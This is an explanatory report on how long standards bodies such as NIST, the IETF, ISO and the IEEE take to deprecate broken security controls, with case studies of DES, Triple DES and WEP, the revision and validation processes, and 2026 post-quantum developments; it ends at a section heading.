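# How quickly technical standards bodies revise guidance once a control is broken

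## What a standards body is and how its delay is measured

A standards body is an organisation that publishes technical requirements for others to follow. It may be a government agency, an industry consortium or an international committee. Many of these requirements concern controls, which are measures meant to prevent a specific harm, such as an encryption method, a login check or a test that an AI model must pass before release. After researchers show that a control does not work, a standards body can go on recommending or permitting it for years.

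The length of a standards body's delay depends on which decision counts as its response. The US government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data, in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a secret DES key in under three days with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, limited DES to older systems in November 1999, withdrew the standard in May 2005 and let federal agencies keep using it until May 2007. Counting from July 1998, the delay was sixteen months to the limit, nearly seven years to the withdrawal or nearly nine years to the end of permitted federal use.

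### Who publishes standards and whom they bind

Six bodies matter most for guidance on computer security and AI.

| Body | What it produces | Whom its documents bind |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, a US government agency | Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and Special Publications on encryption, login and other security matters | US federal agencies and contractors that process data for them |
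| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of engineers | Specifications of internet protocols, such as TLS, which protects web traffic | Nobody by law; software makers follow them so that their products work together |
| IEEE, a professional association of engineers | Standards for electronics and networks, including 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi | Nobody by law; equipment makers follow them for the same reason |
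| Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry consortium | Tests and certification for Wi-Fi equipment | Manufacturers that want its certification mark |
| ISO/IEC, two international organisations that publish jointly | International standards for information technology, including security and AI | Nobody directly, though laws and contracts can require them |
| CEN-CENELEC, two European committees | European Standards, some of which support EU laws | National standards bodies, which must adopt them; companies follow by choice, sometimes to show that they meet an EU law |

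Even NIST has authority only within the federal government. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) sets out the agency's schedule for retiring encryption methods. The schedule applies to federal agencies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. It is voluntary for private organisations such as banks, and it does not cover national security systems. NIST has stopped federal agencies from encrypting with Triple DES, the successor to DES. When it did, Caute_Cautim, a member of an online forum for security professionals, noted that the payment-card industry's rules still treated Triple DES as strong encryption.

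### What the status words mean

Standards bodies rarely remove a failing control in one step. They change its status first, and the words for each status have narrow meanings.

A *deprecated* control is still permitted, but the standards body has marked it for removal and it should not be used in new systems. Barker and Roginsky add that anyone who uses a deprecated algorithm must accept some security risk.

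A *restricted* control is permitted only if the organization using it accepts stated conditions, such as offering an alternative. NIST classifies login codes sent by text message as restricted.

A *disallowed* control is no longer permitted under the standard, usually from a stated date. In NIST's encryption guidance, the ban covers only new encryption and signatures. Agencies may still use a disallowed algorithm to decrypt old files or check old signatures, and NIST calls this *legacy use*. An algorithm can therefore be disallowed for one purpose and permitted for another. Since the start of 2024, for example, agencies may not encrypt with Triple DES but may decrypt with it.

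When NIST withdraws a standard, it moves the document from its list of current publications to its archive. Users may have to stop using the method it specifies that day, or they may have much longer, as they did with DES.

Press reports often confuse these stages, partly because the drafts that standards bodies publish for comment read much like decisions. NIST's 2016 explanation was a reply to press attention over text-message codes, which the agency had only proposed to deprecate. In July 2018 NIST published draft guidance on Triple DES, and the software company Cryptomathic covered it under the headline *3des is officially being retired*. TechTarget's *What is Triple DES and why is it disallowed?* still dates the deprecation to 2018, although it took effect when the final text appeared in March 2019.

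The move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers, has caused similar confusion. NIST's published timeline deprecates the older algorithms after 2030 and requires the new ones by 2035. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, wrote that the federal government had moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported more fully that a presidential order of June 2026 kept the 2035 completion date but set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures on the most important systems.

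The definitions are under revision. In an October 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky proposed that software should treat data under legacy use as no better protected than unencrypted data. NIST's *News & Updates* list for late June to 22 October 2026 contains no final version.

### The dates on the clock

Six dates describe the life of a control after someone finds a fault in it:

- First published break: the date on which public evidence first showed that the control fails to give the protection claimed for it.
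- Practical break: the date on which someone carried out the failure on a real or realistic system at affordable cost.
- Official warning: the date of a notice in which the standards body advises against the control without changing the standard. In 2006, for example, NIST urged agencies to stop relying on signatures made with SHA-1, a hash function, by the end of 2010.
- Deprecation: the date on which the standards body formally marks the control for removal.
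- Disallowance: the date from which the standard no longer permits it.
- End of use: the point at which the control has largely disappeared from working systems. This often comes years after disallowance, because of the installed base, meaning the equipment, software and users that already relied on the control when it broke.

Revision lag is the time from the first published break of a control to its formal deprecation, unless a different start or end is given. It covers the time the standards body took to change its position, but not the time others took to act on the change.

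Some published attacks do not count as the start of a delay. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) describes two such results from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The first attack recovered the secret key of HAWK-256, a small test version of a signature scheme under consideration at NIST, in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK was only a candidate, so there was no guidance to revise. The second result made an existing attack on AES-128, the US government's current encryption standard, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and requires the victim to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. The full cipher still gives the protection claimed for it, so AES has no published break from which to measure a delay.

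### DES

DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who can try them all will find the right one without any mathematical insight into the cipher. The safety of DES therefore depended on the price of computing, which was visibly falling.

The 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES) required a review every five years. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) records that officials reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993. By 1993 there was concern about the key length, but NIST judged the key long enough for the expected life of the standard and promised to consider stronger alternatives in 1998. In 1997 it told agencies they could use Triple DES if they needed more security.

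NIST moved fairly quickly after a machine demonstrated a practical break of DES in 1998. It published a draft revision of the standard in January 1999 and the approved version on 5 November 1999, sixteen months after the break. NIST wrote that it could "no longer support the use of single DES for many applications". The revision effectively deprecated single DES by making Triple DES the preferred method and permitting single DES only in legacy systems.

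NIST proposed to withdraw FIPS 46-3, the standard that specified DES, on 26 July 2004 and did so on 19 May 2005. *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005) explains that DES no longer provided the security that federal information needed. The *DES Transition Plan* (2005), issued the same day, gave agencies two more years but strongly recommended against any continued use.

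The start date is also debatable. In *DES*, a July 2004 post to a cryptography mailing list, Trei complained that the withdrawal had taken "another 7 years". Seven years earlier, in 1997, volunteers pooling ordinary computers over the internet found a DES key in a public contest. That contest is arguably the first published break, since it proved that outsiders could search the keys. But it took thousands of donated machines, and the 1998 machine showed that one modestly funded group could do the same. Counted from the contest, the revision lag is about two and a half years.

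### Triple DES and AES

Triple DES applies DES three times with different keys. This defeated the key search and let organisations keep much of their existing equipment. The agency meant it as a stopgap until the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) was ready. NIST approved AES in November 2001 and planned for the two to coexist during a gradual transition.

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST paper on making encryption easier to replace, gives 23 years for the complete move from Triple DES to AES, subtracting 2001 from 2024. By the calendar it was 22 years and one month, because the last permitted day was 31 December 2023. The figure is a fair measure of how long a migration takes, but it overstates how long officials tolerated a broken control, because NIST considered Triple DES sound for most of that time. In 2005 it told agencies they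 could go on using it for the foreseeable future.

The weakness that eventually mattered lies in the size of the blocks that Triple DES encrypts, which are 64 bits long, as in DES. In a common way of using such ciphers (CBC mode), the sender combines each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

C_i = E(P_i ⊕ C_{i−1})

Here P_i is a block of the message, C_i is its encrypted form, E is the cipher and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Suppose that two encrypted blocks, C_i and C_j, happen to be identical. Then the inputs to the cipher were identical too, and it follows that

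P_i ⊕ P_j = C_{i−1} ⊕ C_{j−1}

An eavesdropper can see everything on the right-hand side, so one who already knows P_j can work out P_i. With 64-bit blocks, such a coincidence becomes likely after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, and with the 128-bit blocks of AES, after about 2^64 blocks.

Cryptographers knew about the weakness of 64-bit block ciphers long before anyone exploited it. *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) explains that people had dismissed the threat as impractical because the attacker needs to know part of the message and gains only a few secret bits per gigabyte. Bhargavan and Leurent's slides quote a 2011 warning from the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway and an ISO committee document that called such ciphers safe within the limit on data encrypted under one key. Web browsers and TLS libraries ignored that limit and never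 changed keys. Bhargavan and Leurent then built an attack, Sweet32, that recovered a secret login cookie from a web connection protected by Triple DES, and presented it at a conference in October 2016.

Sweet32 is clearly the practical break. The first published break is harder to identify, because Triple DES still provided the promised security to anyone who stayed within the limit. According to NIST (2023), the agency set that limit at 2^32 blocks for the three-key version in 2012. In 2017, the year after Sweet32, it cut the limit to 2^20 blocks, about 8 megabytes, and disallowed the weaker two-key version. It deprecated the three-key version in March 2019.

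| Start | End | Interval | Document that fixes the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES: key-search machine, July 1998 | Limited to legacy systems, 5 November 1999 | 1 year 4 months | NIST, revised DES standard |
| DES: same | Standard withdrawn, 19 May 2005 | 6 years 10 months | NIST, withdrawal notice |
| DES: same | Last day for federal agencies, 19 May 2007 | 8 years 10 months | NIST, transition plan |
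| Triple DES: AES approved, November 2001 | Last day for new encryption, 31 December 2023 | 22 years 1 month | Barker and Roginsky |
| Triple DES: Sweet32 presented, October 2016 | Deprecated, March 2019 | 2 years 5 months | Barker and Roginsky |
| Triple DES: same | Last day for new encryption, 31 December 2023 | 7 years 2 months | Barker and Roginsky |

Nearly five of the seven years between Sweet32 and the deadline to stop using Triple DES were advance notice, which NIST gave so that agencies could replace their systems. Whether agencies needed that long is a separate question from how quickly NIST reacted. Triple DES was still in another NIST standard after the deadline, and in early 2025 NIST was taking comments on a proposal to remove it.

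### When the warning comes before the break

This way of measuring delay assumes that researchers publish a failure and officials then respond. In December 2026 the order was different. Matishak and Martin reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

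The next day NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also said it was confident in the new post-quantum standards, after reviewing research in which Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in two of them. According to Johnson, NIST was preparing a faster schedule for deprecating the older algorithms. It had approved *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) only six weeks before.

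Google went further by deciding that, from 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will reject certification authorities (the companies that vouch for websites' identities) that use a common type of key called ECDSA P-256. It gave no reason. A browser maker can do this without waiting for a standards body, which makes it an enforcer, meaning a party that can make a withdrawal take effect.

The research behind the warnings about current systems was still secret on 4 December. Officials had issued a warning and an enforcer had set a deadline, but there was no published break from which to measure the delay. If NIST deprecates these algorithms before anyone publishes an attack, the revision lag will be negative, even though the agencies may have known of the problem for some time. Because the measure uses public dates, it will make officials look faster than they were when they learn of a break privately.

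## How a standard is formally revised, step by step

Once a standards body decides to drop a broken control, it has to draft new text, collect comments and obtain approvals. Its rules usually require at least a few weeks or months for consultation and voting. Actual revisions have taken from eight months to more than six years.

### A NIST Special Publication

NIST publishes most of its detailed encryption guidance as Special Publications, including the schedule that retired Triple DES. NIST (2016) sets out the steps for developing cryptographic standards. Work can start because of a law, a presidential directive, a fall in the cost of computing, an attack, or research that exposes a weakness. NIST announces the project, looks for existing standards it could adopt, and writes a draft. It posts the draft on its website for at least 30 days, publishes the comments, and gives reasons for every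 substantive change. If the comments lead to extensive changes, it may hold another round of comments. The digital identity guidelines, which cover login checks, drew thousands of comments.

The director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is responsible for computer security, reviews the final text. No outsider can veto it, and objectors can delay it only by persuading NIST that another comment period would bring in something new.

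### A Federal Information Processing Standard

A FIPS takes longer because NIST must publish notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and get the Secretary of Commerce's approval. The process is more formal because most FIPS are mandatory for federal agencies. NIST notes that a 2002 law ended agencies' ability to obtain waivers.

NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* lists the usual sequence:

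1. NIST publishes a notice that it intends to write or revise a standard and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days.
2. It may publish a further notice with details of the process and a summary of the comments.
3. It publishes a notice of the draft and takes comments for another 30 to 90 days.
4. It issues a second draft or prepares the final text.
5. NIST's management approves the text and sends it to the Secretary of Commerce.
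6. If the Secretary approves, NIST announces the standard in a final notice.

A new FIPS needs at least 90 days of comment on the draft, and a small revision needs 30. The Secretary can block a standard by rejecting it or, because the procedure sets no time limit for the decision, by not acting on it. To withdraw a FIPS, NIST must also publish a notice, take comments, obtain the Secretary's approval and publish a second notice.

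### An IETF RFC

The IETF publishes its specifications as numbered documents called RFCs. It never edits an RFC after publication, so engineers change one by writing a new RFC that updates or replaces it. Anyone may post a draft. A working group of volunteers usually takes it up and debates it on a mailing list until the chairs judge that there is *rough consensus*, meaning that the group broadly agrees and has dealt with the serious objections, even if some members still dissent. The group does not take binding votes.

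RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 process document, then requires a consultation of the whole organisation, known as the last call. It lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior engineers, makes the final decision. Any IESG member can hold up a draft by registering an objection called a "Discuss", which the draft's authors normally have to resolve. A working group can also stall a revision by failing to agree.

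### An ISO/IEC or European standard

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, in which national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI vote. If a revision keeps the old standard's scope, the committee can start without a new-project ballot. Its experts write a draft, which the national bodies have eight weeks to translate and then twelve weeks to vote on. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

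A final draft goes to a second, eight-week vote, though the committee can skip this if the first vote produced no technical changes. The minimum is therefore 20 weeks, or 28 with the second vote, plus drafting time. ISO's planning targets for a whole project are 18, 24 or 36 months.

CEN-CENELEC works in a similar way, with a twelve-week public enquiry and an eight-week formal vote in which larger countries have more weight. National bodies must then adopt the standard, usually within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The European Commission can also delay a standard that supports an EU law, because companies can use it to show that they meet the law only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

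### How long revisions have taken

Minimum periods are a poor guide to how long a revision actually takes. NIST's *Federal Register Recent Federal Regulation Documents* (2007) includes the notice for a draft revision of HMAC, a method of detecting altered messages, which took 13 months to become final. FIPS 140-3, which sets the requirements for products that perform encryption, took far longer. NIST's *Federal Register Notices (FRN)* dates its second draft to 30 August 2012, and NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140–3* (2019) appeared on 1 May 2019.

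| Revision | Start | End | Interval | Document that fixes the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple DES deprecated (Special Publication) | Draft, July 2018 | Final text, March 2019 | 8 months | Barker and Roginsky |
| DES limited to legacy systems (FIPS) | Draft, January 1999 | Approved, 25 October 1999 (announced 5 November) | 9 months | NIST, revised DES standard |
| DES withdrawn (FIPS) | Proposed, 26 July 2004 | Withdrawn, 19 May 2005 | 10 months | NIST, withdrawal notice |
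| HMAC revised (FIPS) | Draft, June 2007 | Final text, July 2008 | 13 months | NIST, HMAC standard |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 deprecated (RFC) | First draft, June 2018 | Published, March 2021 | 2 years 9 months | IETF, RFC 8996 |
| FIPS 140-3 issued | Second draft, 30 August 2012 | Issued, 1 May 2019 | 6 years 8 months | NIST, issuance notice |

These intervals start with a draft, so they leave out the time the standards body took to decide that it needed one.

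### Scheduled review

NIST and ISO both aim to re-examine each standard at least every five years, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. In ISO's process, called a systematic review, national bodies vote over about five months on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. The IETF has no equivalent. In 2011 it dropped a rule requiring regular reviews of RFCs that had not reached full standard status, and an RFC is now revised only if someone writes a draft.

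At NIST the job belongs to the Crypto Publication Review Board. NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* describes how the Board invites comments on a publication, reviews it internally, proposes a decision and takes comments on the proposal before NIST announces the outcome. As NIST explains, the Board can recommend any of five outcomes:

- Reaffirm: keep the document as it is.
- Update: correct errors or unclear wording without changing the technical content.
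- Revise: make significant changes, which need a new draft and at least one more comment period.
- Convert: withdraw the document and move some of its content elsewhere.
- Withdraw: retire the document, often on a date announced in advance.

NIST lists the dates of every completed review. By January 2026 the Board had finished reviewing 22 publications. The reviews took between four and 31 months from the first call for comments to the final decision, with a median of 13. The Board decided to revise 11 of the publications, and those revisions still had to be drafted. One was FIPS 180, the standard that specifies SHA-1, and its revision has since stalled.

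The review of the SHA-3 standard, FIPS 202, shows how long even a modest change can take. According to NIST (2025), the Board opened the review in July 2023 and proposed an update in September 2024. In March 2025, NIST decided to improve the wording and update passages on SHA-1 and Triple DES to reflect the withdrawal of both, but it still had to publish a draft for comment. NIST decided in November 2022 to move HMAC from a FIPS to a Special Publication. It did not propose withdrawing the FIPS until 23 June 2025, according to NIST's *Federal Register Recent Federal Regulation Documents*.

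### How much delay the review cycle adds

Suppose that a standards body reviews a document every R years and that a break is equally likely at any moment in between. If the break comes t years after the last review, the wait for the next one is R − t. The average wait is

(1/R) ∫₀ᴿ (R − t) dt = R/2

On a five-year cycle, the average wait after a break is 2.5 years. A NIST publication would then spend about 13 months in review, based on the median. If drafting and approval took as long as they did for HMAC, they would add another 13 months. The total time from the break to the revised text would be 56 months, or four years and eight months.

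For ISO, the same 2.5 years plus a five-month review and an 18- to 36-month project add up to about four and a half to six years.

NIST has not kept to a five-year cycle. Of the 22 publications, only one was less than five years old when the Board first called for comments on it. Their median age was about 12 years, counting from the edition under review. The oldest, a 1998 publication on digital certificates, was 23. The Board inherited a stock of old documents when it made its first calls in 2021, but at least one later review also missed the target. According to NIST, the Board did not open a key-management guide from January 2015 for comment until July 2025.

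If R were 12, the average wait would be six years. Irregular reviews lengthen the wait. Suppose half the gaps between reviews last five years and the other half last 15. The average gap is ten years, but a break is three times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one. The average wait is therefore 6.25 years, compared with five years with reviews every ten years.

NIST has also missed its deadline for reviewing the process document. In 2016 it promised a review every five years, but the newest entry on the project page, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, is the announcement of the document's release on 31 March 2016.

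This calculation applies when a standards body waits for the next scheduled review after a control is broken. NIST's rules allow an earlier review if a problem arises, and they list attacks and research findings as reasons to start work. After the Sweet32 attack on Triple DES, for example, NIST cut the permitted amount of data the following year. A scheduled review does not always lead to a change either, and NIST reaffirmed DES at three reviews in a row.

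### Quicker routes

A standards body can react to a break without completing a full revision, but faster routes usually change less. The simplest route is an official warning, which NIST can post on its website or issue as a bulletin without a comment period. A warning has no legal force of its own, so an agency that ignores it still complies with the standard.

Errata correct mistakes in a published text. They carry the authority of the document they correct, but they are a poor way to respond to an attack. NIST does not allow errata updates to change technical content. The IETF uses errata to fix what was wrong at publication, so a method that was sound then and failed later does not qualify. Corrections can also be slow. NIST first invited comments on the AES standard in May 2021 and published an updated version two years later, although the update made no technical changes and NIST recorded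 no comments on the draft.

NIST can also withdraw a publication immediately, without the Board's formal review, but only in cases such as technical errors that harm users. Withdrawal ends the official recommendation but does not by itself remove the method from any product.

The IETF can publish a short RFC solely to change the status of an older one. In March 2011, for instance, RFC 6150 moved the hash function MD4 to "Historic", the label for specifications the IETF no longer recommends. The German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin had published an attack on MD4 15 years earlier, in 1996. The IESG can also, after a last call, reclassify an RFC without publishing a new one. Neither step is legally binding, but both give software makers a reason to remove the method.

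ISO and IEC can issue a corrigendum to fix an error or an amendment to change the technical content. National bodies still vote on an amendment, so it saves time mostly in drafting. If a standard supports an EU law, the European Commission can withdraw its reference from the Official Journal. The standard still exists, but companies can no longer rely on it as evidence that they meet the law.

### Validation: the second queue

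A revised standard does not immediately give US agencies a product they can use. Federal rules require them to use encryption from validated modules, which are software libraries or hardware devices that have passed a check against FIPS 140. NIST runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A manufacturer pays a private laboratory to test its module and send a report to the programme, whose reviewers ask questions about it and eventually issue a certificate.

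The effect is clearest with post-quantum encryption. In August 2024, NIST published standards for two new methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added both in April 2025. According to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026), OpenSSL's certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months after the release and 27 months after the standards. By December, only 23 of the 854 module records in Hurst's collection covered either method, and only 14 covered ML-DSA.

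Customers may still have to wait after the certificate is issued. Some manufacturers build a copy of OpenSSL into their own programs, and updating the library on the computer does not change that copy, so the customer needs a new version from the manufacturer. Hurst points out that an organisation can face a deadline to migrate with no approved product to migrate to. This is a reason for standards bodies to give long notice before disallowing a control, such as the nearly five years NIST gave for Triple DES.

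CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that 30 recent validations took an average of 348 days. In the cases with a detailed public history, modules spent most of their time waiting. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security module, the module stayed on the programme's list for at least 377 days, until June 2026. It waited 329 of those days for a reviewer to start. The review took 25 days, and questions and answers took 23. An Intel module that sec-certs tracked waited 250 of its 341 days.

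David Hawes, who manages the programme, told a government advisory board in early 2026 that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. The decline was not steady. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through validation, reports that the wait for FIPS 140-3 certificates rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024. NIST introduced interim validations in 2024 to reduce the queue.

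The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 contained 182 modules and gave details of 174. Only 12 of these were waiting for a first review, and eight had joined the queue within the previous month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. Reviewers were working on 72 modules, and laboratories had to answer reviewers' questions about another 50.

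Those later stages can still take months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a post-quantum module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, the module was still in the question-and-answer stage.

NIST has reduced the backlog with fewer people. According to CyberScoop, the agency had lost more than 700 jobs in a year by the start of 2026. The Information Technology Laboratory, which writes the encryption standards and runs the validation programme, had 289 staff after losing about 89, or nearly a quarter. A spending bill then before Congress would have cut another $13 million from NIST's laboratories. Hawes said the queue would be much shorter without the departures.

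Hawes wants to cut validation time to days. Until recently, reviewers read hundreds of pages by hand, and many of the files were not machine-searchable. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the process with companies including Amazon and Cisco. Demand for new certificates is likely to grow in the meantime. Under NIST's schedule, modules validated against FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep using them in existing systems but not in new ones.

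## WEP: the first Wi-Fi encryption

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the encryption method in the IEEE's original Wi-Fi standard, the 1997 version of 802.11. Anyone nearby with a radio receiver can pick up a wireless network's traffic. WEP's designers wanted to make eavesdropping about as hard as on a wired network, where an intruder first has to get into the building. By October 2000 researchers had shown that WEP did not achieve this. The IEEE deprecated it in June 2004, three years and eight months later. The payment card industry let shops keep using it until June 2010.

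### How WEP encrypted a packet

Everyone on a WEP network normally shared one secret key. Someone had to enter it on every laptop and on the access point, the base station that links the wireless network to the wired one. The standard specified 40-bit keys because US law restricted exports of stronger encryption. Manufacturers later offered 104-bit keys, which they advertised as 128-bit by counting 24 bits that were not secret.

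To send a packet, a device took four steps:

1. It calculated a checksum of the message with CRC-32, a formula for catching transmission errors, and attached the result.
2. It chose a 24-bit number called the initialisation vector, which was supposed to change with every packet.
3. It fed the vector and the secret key into RC4, a cipher that expands a short key into a long, random-looking *keystream*. (Web encryption used RC4 too, and for much longer.)
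4. It combined the message and checksum with the keystream, bit by bit, and sent the result along with the unencrypted vector.

In symbols, for a message M with checksum c(M), a vector v and a key k:

C = ⟨M, c(M)⟩ ⊕ RC4(v, k)

The receiver read v from the packet, generated the same keystream and combined it with C to recover the message.

### Why each part failed

A keystream is safe to use only once. If two packets have the same vector, they also have the same keystream, which cancels out when an eavesdropper combines them:

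C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the unencrypted packets. As in the Sweet32 attack on Triple DES, anyone who knows or can guess one of them can read the other, but WEP ran into such coincidences far sooner. A 24-bit vector has only N = 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible values. If devices choose vectors at random, the probability that n packets contain no repeat is about

exp(−n² / 2N)

If WEP's 24-bit initialization vectors are chosen at random, the probability that none has repeated falls to one half after n = √(2N ln 2) ≈ 4,823 packets, where N = 2²⁴ is the number of possible vectors. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), considered a busy access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second, or about 417 packets a second. At that rate, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 12 seconds.

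A device that counted through the vectors in order would run out in about 11 hours. But the cards that Borisov and colleagues examined restarted from zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop. The standard also let a device use the same vector for every packet. Longer keys did not help, because the number of vectors stayed the same.

CRC-32 could detect accidental damage but not tampering. The checksum of two combined messages is the combination of their checksums:

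c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y)

An attacker can therefore flip a chosen set of bits, Δ, by combining the encrypted packet with ⟨Δ, c(Δ)⟩. The checksum will still be valid, even though the attacker doesn't know the key or the full message. Borisov and colleagues described how to use this to change a packet's destination address, so that the access point would decrypt the packet and forward it to the attacker over the internet.

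The login check failed as well. An access point sent a random challenge unencrypted, and the device proved that it knew the key by encrypting the challenge and sending it back. An eavesdropper who recorded both messages could work out the keystream and use it to answer any later challenge.

Sharing one key among all devices made these problems worse. Changing the key meant reconfiguring every device, so Borisov and colleagues expected networks to keep the same one for months.

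### From the first warning to a two-minute attack

Jesse Walker, an engineer at Intel, warned the IEEE committee in October 2000 that WEP was "unsafe at any key size" because its initialization vectors were too short. Lecture slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University list an earlier paper on WEP's weaknesses, by Simon, Aboba and Moore, from March 2000. In it, they warned that an attacker who knew the contents of one packet could forge others. Walker's paper is the safer choice for the first published break because it showed that WEP failed to keep traffic private, which was its main purpose. Counting from the March paper instead would add seven months to every interval.

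Borisov and colleagues circulated their results in January 2001, and newspapers reported them in early February. Stuart Kerry, chair of the 802.11 working group, soon responded in a letter, preserved in Slashdot's *Chair of IEEE 802.11 Responds to WEP Security Flaws*. Kerry called WEP "a very effective deterrent" and said the attacks required considerable resources. He thought an attack on a home network very unlikely, and advised anyone concerned about privacy to use WEP. He was right that many people left encryption off, which was worse, but his estimate of the resources an attack required was out of date within six months.

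In August 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir described a way to recover the key itself just by listening, in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*. RC4 begins by using its key to shuffle a table of 256 numbers, and in WEP the first three bytes of that key were the public vector. With certain vectors, the first byte of the keystream suggests a value for one byte of the secret key. That value is right about 5% of the time, while any particular wrong value comes up about 0.4% of the time. After 60 packets with such vectors, the correct value has come up about three times on average, and each wrong one about 0.2 times.

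For each byte of the key, 256 initialization vectors, or one in 65,536, have a simple form that gives a clue to that byte. Collecting 60 of them therefore takes about 3.9 million packets, close to the four million that Fluhrer and colleagues estimated. Because the attacker recovers the key one byte at a time, a 104-bit key takes only about 2.6 times as much computation as a 40-bit key. If the attacker had to try every possible key, the longer key would take 2^64 times as much.

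Fluhrer and colleagues had not tried the attack on a real network. Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin (2001) did, with a $100 wireless card and the network administrator's permission, and described it in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*. They recovered a full key within a week of starting, including the wait for the card to arrive. The attack needed five to six million packets, which they could collect in a few hours. Their report, dated 6 August 2001, marks the point when WEP was broken in practice. When they told Kerry, he welcomed the research and replied that his group was already revising the standard's security.

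The number of packets needed for an attack continued to fall. The Register (2007) reported that a hacker known as KoreK had reduced it to hundreds of thousands in 2004. *Breaking 104 Bit WEP in Less Than 60 Seconds* (Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin, 2007) described an attack with a 95% chance of success using 85,000 packets. Collecting the packets and computing the key took less than two minutes. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* later described an attack that needed 22,500 packets for a 50% chance of success.

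### Why the consortium moved before the committee

The IEEE group had been working on stronger security since July 1999, and the IEEE authorised a dedicated project, 802.11i, on 30 May 2001. One early proposal, WEP2, lengthened the initialisation vector to 128 bits. The attack by Fluhrer and colleagues also worked on WEP2, so the group needed a different design.

Members also disagreed about how strongly to warn people off WEP. A draft said that nobody should use WEP when there was any alternative. In May 2001, Buchman (2001) commented that this overstated the point and proposed "not recommended" instead. *Tentitive Minutes of TGi for Austin November 2001* (Walker, 2001) records a discussion of whether to repair WEP within 802.11i or take the work to the industry consortium that later became the Wi-Fi Alliance. *WLAN Security in Neutral* (Fisher, 2001) reported that wireless equipment was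 selling well and that most vendors did not want to pay for the re-engineering a replacement would require.

The Wi-Fi Alliance announced an interim replacement, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), on 31 October 2002, according to Gartner, a market research company. The Alliance's chairman, Dennis Eaton, said in InternetNews' *WPA* that the committee would need about another year, which was "a little too long". The Alliance could act sooner because it used only the parts of the 802.11i draft that were finished and didn't need new hardware. Most existing products could run WPA after a software update, which probably helped win over manufacturers. By then, poor security was also hurting sales, and a Texas Instruments marketing director told InternetNews that it was the biggest obstacle to adoption.

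Kerry endorsed WPA in the Wi-Fi Alliance's announcement and predicted that 802.11i would be complete by the middle of 2003. It was approved about a year later, on 24 June 2004 according to IEEE (2004), although the Wi-Fi Alliance's press release for the first products based on 802.11i gives 29 July. The amendment deprecated WEP but kept a definition of it so that new equipment could work with old.

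The consortium could also use its certification programme to make manufacturers act. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) announced the first certified WPA products on 29 April 2003, and from September it required WPA in every product it certified. *Wi-Fi Protected Access Security Sees Strong Adoption* (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2004) reported that more than 175 products had been certified by February 2004 and advised users to stop relying on WEP as soon as feasible. The requirement did not apply to equipment already in use, and manufacturers could decide whether to offer updates for it.

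### What the interim fix cost

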